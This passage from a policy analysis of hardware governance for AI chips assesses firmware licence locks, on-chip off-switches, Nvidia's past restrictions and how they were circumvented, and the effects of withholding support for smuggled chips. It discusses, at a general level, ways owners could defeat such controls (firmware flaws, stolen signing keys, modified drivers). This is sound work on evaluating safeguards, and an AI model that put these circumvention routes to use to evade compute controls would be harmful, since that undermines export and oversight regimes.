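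A flaw in the firmware would be worse, because exploiting it takes no special equipment once somebody has found it. Extracting a unique key from each chip is work that grows with the number of chips, whereas an attacker who finds a programming error shared by every chip can write one exploit and copy it to all of them. Rohlf (2024), a security researcher who compares these mechanisms to the copy protection on films and games, bases much of his scepticism on this difference. He thinks a state would invest far more in finding such an error than anyone has invested in breaking into iPhones.

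Fixing the error is also harder than usual. Suppose a chip's rollback counter stands at 10, release 12 contains a flaw, and release 13 repairs it. The chip will still load release 12, because its signature is valid and its number is high enough. To fix the flaw for good, the owner must install release 13 and raise the counter, and an owner who wants to escape the licence will not do that. The regulator could withhold new licences until the chip reported that it was running release 13. This would catch owners who had neglected to update, but it would not stop an owner who had already used the flaw to disable the licence check, since that owner no longer needs a new licence.

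Finally, an attacker could steal a signing key. With the regulator's key, the attacker could forge licences for any chip. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, so that one stolen key would not be enough. Theft of the maker's key would be worse, because the attacker could sign new firmware that has no licence check. A dishonest employee could do similar damage by hiding a back door in an official release. Requiring more regulators' signatures would not prevent either attack, because the regulators' public keys are stored in the firmware that the maker signs. Under this design, a government can decide who gets a licence, but it relies on the maker to keep the licence check secure.

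### Off-switches in the chip's circuits

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a design that would remove most of this dependence on firmware. Thousands of small security blocks would be spread across each accelerator. Each block would control a simple but essential piece of the chip's logic, such as a switch that routes data or a circuit that adds numbers, and that piece would stop working if the block's authorisation ran out.

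Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. It generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to the licence issuer, which signs a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature, increases its allowance, and then reduces it by one for each operation it performs. The block doesn't need a record of old licences, because a new random number is extremely unlikely to match an old one.

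The public key is part of each block's wiring, so replacing the firmware does not change it. Firmware may still carry messages between the blocks and the outside world, but the blocks do not rely on it for security. The chip would still stop without licences even if its owner replaced all of Nvidia's software, including the firmware, or someone stole the maker's firmware key.

The number of blocks is the main defence against physical attack. A firmware lock can be defeated at a single signature check, but an attacker here would have to disable most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the logic around them. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. He designed the system mainly to resist a secret project with perhaps a billion dollars to spend on unlocking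 10,000 or more chips, and treats resisting an openly hostile state as a more ambitious goal.

Having many blocks does not help if they all share a weakness. An error in the signature circuit, or theft of the licensing key, could unlock them all at once. Petrie proposes mixing several designs on the same chip, including some that use no cryptography, and using different keys for different batches of chips. Because the key is hard-wired, nobody can repair a faulty block with an update. The blocks can also only go into new chips, so introducing them would involve the years of delay that Petrie and Aarne estimated for any change to the circuits.

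### From firmware to tamper-proof chips

CNAS proposed introducing enforcement in stages, so that governments do not have to wait for the most secure hardware. Firmware updates would first add a basic operating licence to exported chips, as an extra precaution for sales to places where smuggling is a serious risk. The next chips would be tamper-evident, so inspectors could see traces of an attack. Later generations would move towards resisting tampering without regular inspections. CNAS estimated that leading firms could reach adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of work.

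The stages suit different opponents. O'Gara and colleagues, using categories from CNAS, distinguish attackers who spend little and fear discovery, attackers who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and attackers who don't care who finds out. A firmware licence might be enough to restrain a company with a legal business to protect. Tamper-evident chips could deter a better-funded company if inspectors visit. A state that openly seizes a data centre has no reason to hide its tampering, so protection depends entirely on how hard the lock is to break.

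Some of the doubts come from people who know the proposals well. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power and AI policy, co-wrote the RAND report that described offline licensing. But a paper he wrote with Girish Sastry and others called hardware-based remote enforcement "highly speculative" and "unproven", as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Ansari's survey of 20 mechanisms classes both on-chip metering and hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. The H100 already has counters that track its operations and data transfers, but Ansari considers them a poor basis for enforcement against a determined owner because they are meant for debugging and firmware can access them.

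These doubts count more against Petrie's one-year timetable than against his basic reasoning. Secure boot, rollback protection and attestation are all in commercial use, and a licence check needs little else. But nobody has shown publicly that the combination would hold up for years against an owner with thousands of chips and a strong motive to break it. Ansari thinks governments should aim for tamper evidence, backed by inspections like those for nuclear materials, rather than a perfect lock. That could work between countries that have agreed to inspections, but the owner of a smuggled cluster will not admit inspectors, so the firmware would have to resist tampering without that backing.

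## How well have Nvidia's own software locks held?

Nvidia has several times restricted what its GPUs can do, mostly for commercial reasons. Customers and volunteers tried to get around the restrictions, sometimes with a lot of money at stake, so the results give some evidence of how well checks in drivers and firmware work. One restriction kept an unofficial driver slow for years. Another, on cryptocurrency mining, partly failed within three weeks because Nvidia itself released a driver without it.

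### Signed firmware and the Nouveau driver

In September 2014 an Nvidia engineer told the developers of Nouveau, a Linux driver written by volunteers, that some functions of the company's new Maxwell chips would work only with firmware signed by Nvidia (Ritger, 2014, *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security*). The restricted set was small, but he expected it to grow in later generations. He also offered to work out how Nvidia could release the signed firmware for Nouveau to use, so the company probably wanted to secure the chip rather than shut the volunteers out.

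The firmware took another 17 months to arrive, until Courbot submitted it to the standard Linux firmware collection in February 2016 (*Signed firmware for NVIDIA Maxwell 2 GPUs*). It let Nouveau use the 3-D graphics hardware on Nvidia's GTX 900 cards, but Nouveau still could not raise the cards' clock speed (Phoronix, *NVIDIA's Signed Firmware Blobs Land In Linux-Firmware Git*).

Clock speed is the number of steps a chip's circuits take each second. These cards start at a low speed, and the official driver raises it when there is work to do. Raising it safely also requires managing power and heat. According to Nouveau's feature table, Nouveau could not control the fan on second-generation Maxwell chips without signed firmware. Phoronix's *Trying Out Nouveau's Accelerated Pascal Support With DRM-Next, Mesa 17.2-dev* suggested that a full solution might have to wait until Nvidia released its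 signed power-management firmware.

Larabel measured how much the restriction reduced performance in *Nouveau Git Maxwell vs. NVIDIA Linux Driver* (January 2017). He tested the GTX 980, a powerful card with the restriction, and the GTX 750 Ti, a cheaper first-generation Maxwell card without it. The table gives frames per second for four of his nine tests.

| Game | GTX 750 Ti, Nouveau | GTX 750 Ti, official driver | GTX 980, Nouveau | GTX 980, official driver |
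|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xonotic (low detail) | 339 | 364 | 219 | 366 |
| Portal | 205 | 294 | 79 | 772 |
| Counter-Strike: Global Offensive | 59 | 119 | 34 | 203 |
| Dota 2 | 25 | 74 | 9 | 129 |

With Nouveau, the GTX 980 reached a median of 17 per cent of its speed with the official driver, compared with 70 per cent for the GTX 750 Ti. The GTX 980, the more expensive card, was faster in all nine tests with Nvidia's driver but slower in all nine with Nouveau. Less mature code for the newer chip may explain some of the gap, but clock speed probably explains most of it. Nouveau did no better with the next generation, reaching between 5 and 26 per cent of the official driver's speed in four games when Larabel tested the GTX 1080 in April 2017 (*GTX 1000 Series Nouveau Pascal*).

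This changed in late 2023, when Nouveau gained support for Nvidia's signed GSP firmware. Phoronix reported that the firmware let Nouveau raise the clock speeds of GeForce RTX 20 and RTX 30 cards. Nouveau could not work on RTX 40 cards without it. The RTX 20 series came out in 2018, so its first buyers had waited about five years for this.

Owners of the GTX 900 and GTX 1000 series gained nothing, because those cards have no GSP. Nvidia's newest drivers no longer support them either, so owners who want an up-to-date driver are left with Nouveau, and its low speed now matters more.

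Nouveau reached these higher speeds because Nvidia supplied the missing code, not because Nouveau's developers defeated the signature check. Nouveau now depends on that code.

### The limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, people could earn money by using GPUs to compute the enormous numbers of hashes needed to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners bought so many gaming cards that gamers struggled to find them. On 18 February, Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that the driver for its forthcoming GeForce RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and roughly halve its speed. The company would sell miners a separate line of cards without display outputs.

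Nvidia was confident in the limiter before the card went on sale, as PC Gamer reported in *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*. TechPowerUp quoted Bryan Del Rizzo, a public relations director at Nvidia, describing a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware. Nvidia gave few technical details, but the handshake probably let the card confirm that it was working with an official driver.

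The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February. By 16 March, journalists had found that an official test driver, version 470.05, lacked much of the limiter. The card's mining speed rose from 25 million hashes per second to between 45 and 50 million, according to Notebookcheck. Nvidia said it had accidentally included code meant for internal development, and withdrew the driver.

Withdrawing the driver did little good because many people already had copies. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, noted that the card accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it, and that the driver had no expiry date. A signature identifies who released a program but does not guarantee that the program still contains a restriction. The damage was limited because the driver was for Windows, whereas industrial miners preferred Linux, and because some checks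 still worked, including one on the card's connection to the computer.

In response, Nvidia began shipping a revised RTX 3060 in May 2021 and extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, explained that the firmware on these cards required a minimum driver version, so miners could not use older drivers that lacked the limiter. This is a form of driver rollback protection. Wuebbling, in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, confirmed that cards already sold would keep their full mining speed.

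The revised limiter lasted longer:

- **August 2021:** NiceHash, a mining software company, recovered about 70 per cent of full speed, as TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* later recounted. Another program used the remaining capacity to mine a second cryptocurrency at the same time.
- **7 May 2022:** NiceHash announced that it had recovered full speed on most of the affected cards (The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) carried the news the next day). In its own test, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* raised an RTX 3080 Ti from 77 million hashes per second to about 109 million.
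- **Later in 2022:** Two models had a newer version of the limiter, which initially held. NiceHash then recovered 90 per cent of their speed too, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022. Nvidia dropped the limiter about a month later, in driver 522.25. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that the release notes did not mention the change. Users discovered it by running mining software. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) confirmed the removal on an RTX 3080 Ti, whose speed rose from 75 million to 103 million hashes per second.

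The limiter took away roughly a quarter of the mining that a card bought in late May 2021 could otherwise have done by September 2022, assuming its owner installed each public workaround as it appeared. Such a card would have run at 50 per cent of its full mining speed until August 2021, 70 per cent until the following May and full speed after that.

It is hard to say whether this helped gamers. Card prices had been falling since at least the start of 2022, before the full workaround appeared, as cryptocurrency prices fell and mining became less profitable. Nvidia also had commercial reasons for the limiter. Smith thought the company wanted to steer miners towards its more expensive mining cards and to avoid a flood of second-hand gaming cards when the boom ended.

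### Licences for virtual GPUs

Nvidia's licensing for virtual GPUs is much closer to the gating that some governance researchers propose. A data centre can divide one physical GPU among several virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a server. Nvidia licenses the software that does this, mainly to companies that give their staff remote desktops or graphics workstations.

NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* describes how the check works. When a virtual machine starts, it requests a licence over the network from a licence server and keeps it until it shuts down. A machine without a licence begins at full capability and then deteriorates:

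| Time since start | Graphics | CUDA |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 minutes | Full speed | Full speed |
| After 20 minutes | At most 15 frames per second | Slower |
| After 24 hours | At most 3 frames per second | Stops working |

After 24 hours, limits on memory and other resources may also prevent some applications from running properly. The same schedule applies to some physical GPUs that customers use for professional graphics, either directly or through a virtual machine. A developer who trains models directly on a data-centre GPU does not normally need one of these licences.

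Nvidia has changed the penalty for running virtual GPUs without a licence over the years. Under one version of the *GRID Licensing Guide*, unlicensed virtual GPUs kept working at full capability and Windows users only saw warnings. Under an earlier edition of the *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, they were capped at 3 frames per second and had no CUDA from the moment the machine started. The current schedule is less strict and gives customers a day to repair a broken licence server before CUDA stops. Nvidia still disables CUDA on unlicensed machines. *Luxmark causes a segmentation fault on an unlicensed Linux client* (2026), part of its version 20 documentation, attributes an application crash to this restriction.

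People have evaded the licence check, and workarounds are publicly known. Nvidia has still kept selling licences, probably because most of its customers are businesses that want technical support and want to avoid being sued. The lock works commercially as long as most customers find it easier to pay than to cheat.

Nvidia relies on contracts rather than software to enforce some of its licences. When several people share one virtual GPU to run applications, each needs a licence, but the software checks for only one. For some other uses it does not check for a licence at all, and Nvidia's status command reports the product as licensed whether or not the customer has paid.

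### Terms of use as a lock

Nvidia also uses contracts to keep its cheaper gaming cards out of data centres. The Register (2018) reported in January that the company had added a clause to the licence for its GeForce and Titan drivers, forbidding "datacenter deployment" except for blockchain processing. In 2021 Nvidia was trying to keep blockchain miners away from GeForce cards. Its driver licence of February 2025 still contains the ban but no longer includes the exception.

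The driver does not check whether it is running in a data centre, so the clause restrains only people who are unwilling to break it. Even they may have found it unclear. Lambda Labs' *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban* noted that Nvidia had not defined "datacenter", and that the clause applied only to drivers released after the change. A customer could therefore lawfully keep using an older driver until they needed a newer one.

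The clause still seems to have had some effect on large companies. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Nvidia's best gaming GPUs are arguably more cost-effective for AI than its data-centre GPUs, but legal and practical reasons have kept companies from exploiting this advantage. The legal and practical effects are difficult to separate, because Nvidia's drivers also block some of the fast communication between gaming GPUs that data-centre GPUs have, which makes a cluster of gaming cards less useful even if nobody enforces the clause.

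Part of that restriction has since failed. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) describes how Tiny Corp, an American start-up, released modified drivers in 2024 that let RTX 4090 gaming cards exchange data directly. The hardware could already do this, and Nvidia had blocked it only in the driver. The paper also cites reports that Chinese users were running AI on RTX 3090 and 4090 cards, and suggests that such drivers could make those installations more effective.

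Contract terms are a much weaker lock on smuggled chips. The 2025 licence forbids users to bypass technical limits and requires them to obey US export law. If they break any term, the licence ends automatically and they must destroy their copies of the driver. But a smuggler has already accepted the risk of breaking export law, and the driver keeps working after the licence ends.

### Why some locks lasted longer

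| Restriction | Where the check ran | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed under Nouveau | Signed firmware | About five years for cards from 2018, longer for older ones | Nvidia supplied firmware for the newer cards |
| Mining limiter, first RTX 3060 | Driver, card firmware and chip | Less than three weeks | Nvidia released a driver without much of it |
| Mining limiter, cards from May 2021 | The same, with a minimum driver version | About a year | Mining software recovered full speed |
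| Virtual GPU licences | Software on the customer's machines | Still in use in 2026 | Some users evade it |
| GeForce data-centre ban | Contract only | In force since about the end of 2017 | Some users ignore it |

Where the check runs explains part of this pattern. Nouveau needed code that only Nvidia could sign, whereas Tiny Corp could change a driver that ran on the owner's computer. But the mining limiter also used firmware and the chip itself, and it held up less well than the purely contractual ban on GeForce cards in data centres. A handshake with the hardware is of limited use if the owner can satisfy it and still mine at full speed.

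The locks also differ in what the chip does by default. The GTX 980 starts at low speed and stays there unless it has signed firmware. The RTX 3060 runs fast unless its limiter detects mining and slows it down, so a miner gains speed if the limiter fails. Virtual GPUs also start at full speed. A governance mechanism would be safer if it followed the GTX 980 and kept the chip slow or idle until it received permission. The offline licences that Petrie proposed work this way.

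The mining limiter also had to recognise Ethereum mining, which Smith considered easy because mining consists almost entirely of reading from random places in memory, unlike games and most other programs. Miners still got past the limiter. A rule that allowed a chip to run AI models but not train them would be harder to enforce, since running and training both consist largely of matrix multiplication.

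These differences in design may matter less than who wanted to break each lock. Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 could make about $5 a day in profit in March 2021. If the limiter removed half of that, the owner of 10,000 cards was losing about $25,000 a day, and a software company could serve thousands of such owners with one workaround. Nouveau's users had much less reason to attack Nvidia's signature check, because they could install the official driver for free. The signature check had the strongest design but also the least motivated opponents, so the fact that it has lasted does not show that signed firmware would survive a well-funded attack.

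### What would change with a state-backed owner?

A state-backed owner of AI chips would have a stronger motive to break a lock than any miner. Suppose an accelerator does work worth $2 an hour, or $48 a day. A lock that stopped 10,000 of them would cost the owner $480,000 a day, nearly twenty times the loss in the mining example. The owner would also have little reason to fear a lawsuit from Nvidia, so the virtual GPU licences and the data-centre ban, like Intel On Demand, offer almost no guidance on whether a lock would hold against it.

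Secrecy would help the owner too. Journalists noticed the faulty RTX 3060 driver within days, and Nvidia was shipping revised cards two months later. NiceHash announced its workarounds because it wanted miners to use them. A government programme would keep its workarounds secret, so the maker might keep selling chips with the same flaw and a regulator might keep trusting a lock that no longer worked. O'Gara and colleagues call for more research on how owners could circumvent throttling on current chips. The public record of attacks on gaming cards is a poor substitute for that research because it leaves out whatever the best-funded attackers have found.

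Nvidia would also have less reason to maintain a governance lock carefully than it had with its mining limiter, because a governance lock might reduce its sales. The company had its own reasons to limit mining, and it still released a faulty driver and later removed the limiter without announcing it. A regulator would need to inspect new firmware, including developer-only versions, before Nvidia signed it, because one unrestricted release could circulate indefinitely.

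An AI lock could still be worthwhile even if it eventually failed. The revised mining limiter took about a year to fail completely, cutting a card's mining speed by 30 to 50 per cent in the meantime. A lock that stopped an AI chip altogether for a year would do the owner far more harm. If the chip had a useful life of four years, the owner would lose a quarter of it, and probably the most valuable quarter, when the chip was still close to the best available. A state that had prepared a workaround before the chips arrived would lose much less.

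## What happens when a maker withholds drivers, updates and repairs?

Nvidia left Russia in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine, and in China it cannot repair or replace the accelerators that US export rules restrict. Neither case involved a lock in the chip, so they give some idea of how withholding support alone affects an owner. The effect depends heavily on what the maker withholds. Anyone can copy a driver, but it is harder to find a substitute for a licence that needs renewing, a spare part or an experienced engineer.

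### Russia after 2022

Nvidia left Russia in stages. Kholodnova's *The technology company “Nvidia” has finally left Russia* reports that the company stopped selling hardware there in March 2022, and in July stopped selling and renewing licences for its cloud gaming software. In September the United States banned exports of advanced Nvidia and AMD accelerators to Russia and China. Nvidia then said it was ending all activity in Russia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Cease All Russia Operations as Ukraine War Rages On* (2022).

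Ordinary drivers seem to have stayed available in Russia, apart from an outage that lasted about a day and was probably an accident. On 23 October 2024, more than two years after sales ended, users there found that they could not download driver updates from Nvidia's website or through its app. *Nvidia blocks access to video card driver updates for users from Russia* (Volokita, 2024) reported similar problems in Belarus and said that the downloads still worked through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. By the next day they worked without one. *Users in Russia and Belarus Can Again Download Nvidia Drivers* (www1.ru, 2024) presumed a technical fault, and Nvidia did not comment.

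Other companies' blocks did not achieve much more. TechSpot reported that Intel stopped driver downloads in Russia in 2022 but restored them later that year, citing its warranty obligations. When Russian users could not download Windows from Microsoft's website, they could again get around the block with a VPN, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Seems To Be Blocking Windows 11 And 10 Downloads In Russia*. A maker could be stricter and give drivers only to customers who prove what they own, but a single customer could still pass the file on, and it would work on other people's chips.

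Losing the cloud gaming licences did more damage. They covered GRID, Nvidia's software for virtual GPUs. Andreikovets's *Nvidia no longer sells cloud gaming software licenses to Russian companies* cites a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant that, without GRID, a server with two Nvidia cards could serve only two players at once instead of eight, presumably one per card. Operators lost three-quarters of the capacity of hardware they already owned, and cloud gaming prices in Russia began to rise. Kommersant also expected trouble at the supercomputers of Sberbank, Yandex and the telephone company MTS, which used the same technology.

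Withholding hurt operators here because the software checked for a valid licence, so they kept needing something new from Nvidia. A driver has no such check, and even licensed software can keep working after support ends if the licence has no end date. When Nvidia retired an old version of its licence server in July 2023, it stopped providing downloads, fixes and technical help, but told customers that servers they had already installed would continue to work in read-only mode.

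Russia also lost some of Nvidia's local staff. Mezha.Media, citing Forbes Russia, reported that Nvidia had more than 300 employees there before the invasion and about 240 by the autumn of 2022, mostly engineers. The company offered to move them abroad and chartered planes for those who agreed. Those who refused got severance pay and presumably stayed, so some expertise remained in Russia, though without access to Nvidia's internal documents or source code.

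Nvidia hardware kept reaching Russia through middlemen. Russian companies have bought more than €100 million worth of Nvidia products since the invasion, according to an investigation by the Finnish broadcaster Yle, reported in RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*. Morales (2026), in *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia*, adds that most of the exporters made only one shipment, which makes them hard to catch in time. The trade may now include current data-centre equipment. Amir (2026), in *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*, describes a reseller offering Russian buyers servers with Nvidia's B300, a recent Blackwell accelerator.

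### Repairing banned chips in China

The United States barred the H100 from China in September 2022, before its launch, along with the A100, which had been on sale for more than two years. Many reached China anyway, and some have since run day and night for years. As they began to fail, a repair trade grew up around them. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report from July of that year, put the number of specialist repair firms at around a dozen and interviewed two of them in Shenzhen:

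| | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier business | Repairing gaming GPUs for 15 years | Renting out GPUs |
| Began repairing AI chips | Late 2024 | 2025 |
| Capacity | Up to 500 chips a month | Up to 200 chips a month |
| Price per repair | 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) | About 10 per cent of the chip's original price |

The first firm has a test room for up to 256 servers, where it can reproduce the conditions of a customer's data centre. The firms test software, repair fans and circuit boards, diagnose memory faults and replace broken parts. They have no official supply of Nvidia components, so they probably get many of their spares from dead boards or general electronics suppliers.

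At these prices repairs are affordable. Industry sources told Reuters that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. If each repair costs 10 per cent of the original price, an owner pays 2 to 5 per cent of that price a year and loses the use of the chip while it is away. In other countries Nvidia usually replaces a faulty GPU under a warranty that normally lasts three years.

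Nvidia told Reuters that using restricted products without approved hardware, software and support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". But the repair firms' customers evidently find the chips useful without Nvidia's help, since they pay $2,000 to have one fixed. Nvidia also had an interest in playing down smuggling, because members of Congress had introduced bills that would require location tracking. Its statement may be closer to the truth for very large clusters, where owners need help with much more than broken boards.

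Owners of smuggled chips have found software easier to obtain than repairs. A single Nvidia driver package supports the H100 and A100 as well as the H800 and A800, the reduced versions Nvidia designed for sale in China. Legal buyers of the reduced chips need the same file as owners of smuggled full versions, so Nvidia cannot withhold it from the smuggled chips without cutting off the legal buyers or adding a check that tells the chips apart.

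### What US law says about servicing smuggled chips

Nvidia would risk breaking the law if it supported illegally exported chips. The last of the ten general prohibitions in the US export regulations covers dealings with goods that someone has exported illegally or is about to. *Part 736*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, is current to April 2026. Among other things, it forbids companies to sell, buy, store, use, transport or "otherwise service" such an item "in whole or in part".

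General Prohibition Ten applies when three things are true: the item falls under the export regulations, a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur, and the person dealing with it knows this. Suppose a trader ships an H100 to Malaysia and then on to Shenzhen without the necessary licence. An American engineer who knows the chip's history and repairs it commits a separate violation, even if she had nothing to do with the shipment. The prohibition also applies to a later buyer who knows the history. The regulations allow exceptions to some of the other prohibitions but none to this one.

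Knowledge is the difficult condition. Under the regulations it includes awareness of a high probability, so a company cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious signs. But when somebody downloads a driver from a public page, Nvidia normally does not know which chip it is for. A support engineer who logs in to a customer's cluster and reads the serial numbers is at much greater legal risk. The text does not mention software updates, and whether they count as service probably depends on how much the supplier knows about the recipient. If chips reported their location, Nvidia would know more and would have to refuse help more often.

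General Prohibition Ten does not forbid servicing an A100 that a Chinese company bought legally before September 2022, because its export broke no rules. Nvidia would still need a licence to send a controlled replacement to China, so the owner may end up using the same repair shop as owners of illegally exported chips.

The law has less effect on the repair shop itself. Buying, selling and repairing Nvidia GPUs is legal in China. The American rule is worded broadly enough to cover a repair in Shenzhen, but US officials have little power to enforce it there. The repairers who spoke to Reuters still asked for anonymity because they did not want attention from either government.

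### How a frozen stack ages

So far, owners of smuggled chips have had little need to freeze their software stack, because they can copy each new driver. They would need to if new drivers came with firmware containing a licence check they wanted to avoid, or if Nvidia found an effective way to restrict its downloads. Programs already on a frozen stack keep running, but problems arise when the owner wants to add newer software.

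Nvidia's Volta generation, launched in 2017, shows how long software remains available for an old data-centre chip while its maker still cooperates. The compiler in CUDA 13 cannot build programs for Volta, according to NVIDIA's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support*, though programs built with earlier versions still run. Nvidia was still updating Volta's last driver series, 580, in June 2026, when it issued release notes for version 580.167.08 (NVIDIA, 2026).

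| Date | What changes for Volta owners | Years since launch |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Nvidia's newest compiler no longer builds programs for the chip | 8 |
| 2026 | PyTorch supports the chip only in its oldest CUDA build | 9 |
| Mid-2028 | Driver updates, including security fixes, end | 11 |

After Nvidia dropped Volta from new versions of cuDNN, its closed library of neural network routines, PyTorch dropped Volta from its CUDA 12.8 build. Its *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11* explained that keeping Volta in that build would prevent the project from updating cuDNN for everyone else. PyTorch had already removed two older chip generations from its newer builds, partly to match Nvidia's own support, according to its *CUDA toolkit version and architecture support update*. A Volta owner could compile a new version of PyTorch with an old cuDNN, but would then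 have to fix whatever broke.

If Nvidia treats the H100 as it treated Volta, new compilers will support it until about 2030 and new drivers until about 2033. By then most owners will care more about its speed and power consumption than about software support.

A frozen stack goes out of date sooner than this, because the owner stops receiving drivers long before Nvidia stops making them. An owner who froze an H100 cluster on the 535 driver series in mid-2023 could still run programs built with CUDA 12, but would need an extra compatibility package for CUDA 13, according to Nvidia's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions*. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA CUDA Toolkit 13.0 Is Out* reports that CUDA 13, which came out two years later, normally requires driver 580.65.06 or newer on Linux. PyTorch 2.11 still offered a CUDA 12.6 build that covered the H100 in 2026, so this owner would have had about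 three years of new PyTorch releases without much extra work.

The effect also depends on when the stack is frozen. Somebody who froze it in mid-2025, just before the 580 series appeared, would have lost easy access to the newest CUDA within weeks. PyTorch's CUDA 12 builds would have given them at least several more months. The compatibility package, another file that people can copy, might help for longer in both cases.

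Some losses begin sooner. The owner gets no further security fixes, which is dangerous for a cloud company whose customers run their own code on its machines, but less so for a laboratory that runs only its own programs on an isolated network. When an aging host computer fails, its replacement may need a newer version of Linux that the old driver does not support. GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA confirm upcoming driver will be the last for Maxwell, Pascal* (2025) predicted the same problem for older graphics cards.

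New models that need compute kernels or number formats found only in recent libraries are hard to run on software that no longer gets updates. The owner can convert the model, write the missing kernels or keep using older models. Three years is a reasonable estimate of how long an owner can keep up with little work. After that, the old software still runs, but adapting it takes more and more labour.

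### The chip-design software cutoff of 2025

In 2025 the American government briefly made several software makers in another industry withhold products from China at the same time. The ban covered certain electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use to design chips. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens control more than 70 per cent of the Chinese EDA market. On 23 May the Commerce Department told Cadence and Siemens that they needed a licence to export the software to China, and Synopsys received a similar letter on 29 May (Synopsys, 2025).

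The companies reacted quickly. Chinese customers could no longer download Cadence's software or Siemens's Calibre program, according to Caixin Global's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025), though existing licences still worked. Free Malaysia Today's *Synopsys halts China sales due to US export restrictions* (2025) reported that Synopsys stopped selling in China and closed its support website to Chinese customers. DIGITIMES noted that this affected even the local staff of multinational companies.

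The ban soon weakened, and it ended in less than six weeks. Presidents Trump and Xi spoke by telephone on 5 June, and within days some Chinese engineers said that the Synopsys and Cadence support sites were working again, according to Tom's Hardware's *Vital chipmaking software access restored to China*. By 12 June Synopsys had resumed some sales to existing customers, but not of its main design tools. The department withdrew the restrictions on 2 July, as Synopsys (2025) announced the same day. Siemens restored full access, according to *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (Hemmelgarn, 2025).

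The restrictions still had consequences, including for the sellers. Synopsys missed its revenue forecasts that September, and its shares fell by nearly 18.5 per cent. Reuters reported that its chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, blamed deals that fell through, largely because the restrictions disrupted the start of new chip designs in China. He also mentioned difficulties at a major customer that manufactures chips. Synopsys (2026) reports that the affected part of the business was growing again by August 2026.

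Ghazi's explanation suggests that withholding affects new projects before it affects existing ones. A team halfway through a design can finish with the tools it has, but a team about to start one may hesitate if it could lose support for those tools within a year. The same would probably be true of someone planning a new AI cluster.

EDA companies have more leverage than Nvidia has through CUDA, because they usually sell licences that expire, while CUDA is free and has no expiry date. If the ban had continued, EDA customers would have lost working tools as their licences ran out. But the government reversed the ban quickly, and customers will take a threat to withhold software less seriously if they expect the government to trade it away in the next negotiation. The threat may still encourage them to look for Chinese alternatives.

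### A slow tax or an inconvenience?

Withholding drivers, updates and repairs may impose a gradual burden that grows with the size of the cluster, or it may be an inconvenience that the grey market offsets. The figures from Shenzhen allow a rough test of these two readings of the evidence.

If each GPU needs repair every two to five years, a cluster of 10,000 has 2,000 to 5,000 failures a year, or 5 to 14 a day. If a repair takes two weeks, about 80 to 190 chips are out for repair at any time, so the operator needs spares equal to 1 or 2 per cent of the cluster. The two Shenzhen firms could together repair 700 chips a month, enough for 17,000 to 42,000 GPUs. A cluster of 100,000 would need 1,700 to 4,200 repairs a month, so its operator would have to use many more firms or set up its own workshop.

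An interrupted training run costs more on a larger cluster, though the repair bill per chip is no higher. The operator has to find the fault without Nvidia's engineers, and on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, an extra hour of searching could waste 10,000 GPU-hours. But large operators can employ a permanent repair team and spread its cost over many chips, whereas the owner of eight GPUs has to pay a repair shop.

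For owners with up to a few thousand GPUs, the second reading fits better, because they can copy the software and repairs cost them a few per cent of the hardware's price each year. That is little compared with what they pay for the chips. In 2025, Chinese traders were asking more than 3 million yuan, about $420,000, for a server with eight B200 GPUs. For clusters of tens of thousands, withholding is probably a real burden, but nobody has published the repair records or downtime of a large smuggled cluster. Russia's traced imports are too small to provide that evidence. At the Chinese price, the $108 million spent on them would have bought about 260 servers, or some 2,000 GPUs, and part of the money went on small Jetson modules of the kind found in missile wreckage.

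Losing a few per cent a year would rarely persuade an owner to give up a working cluster. The threat of losing Nvidia's support is more likely to deter legal customers, who still have it, from tampering with a governance mechanism.

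## How hard is it to replace the maker's driver on a governed chip?

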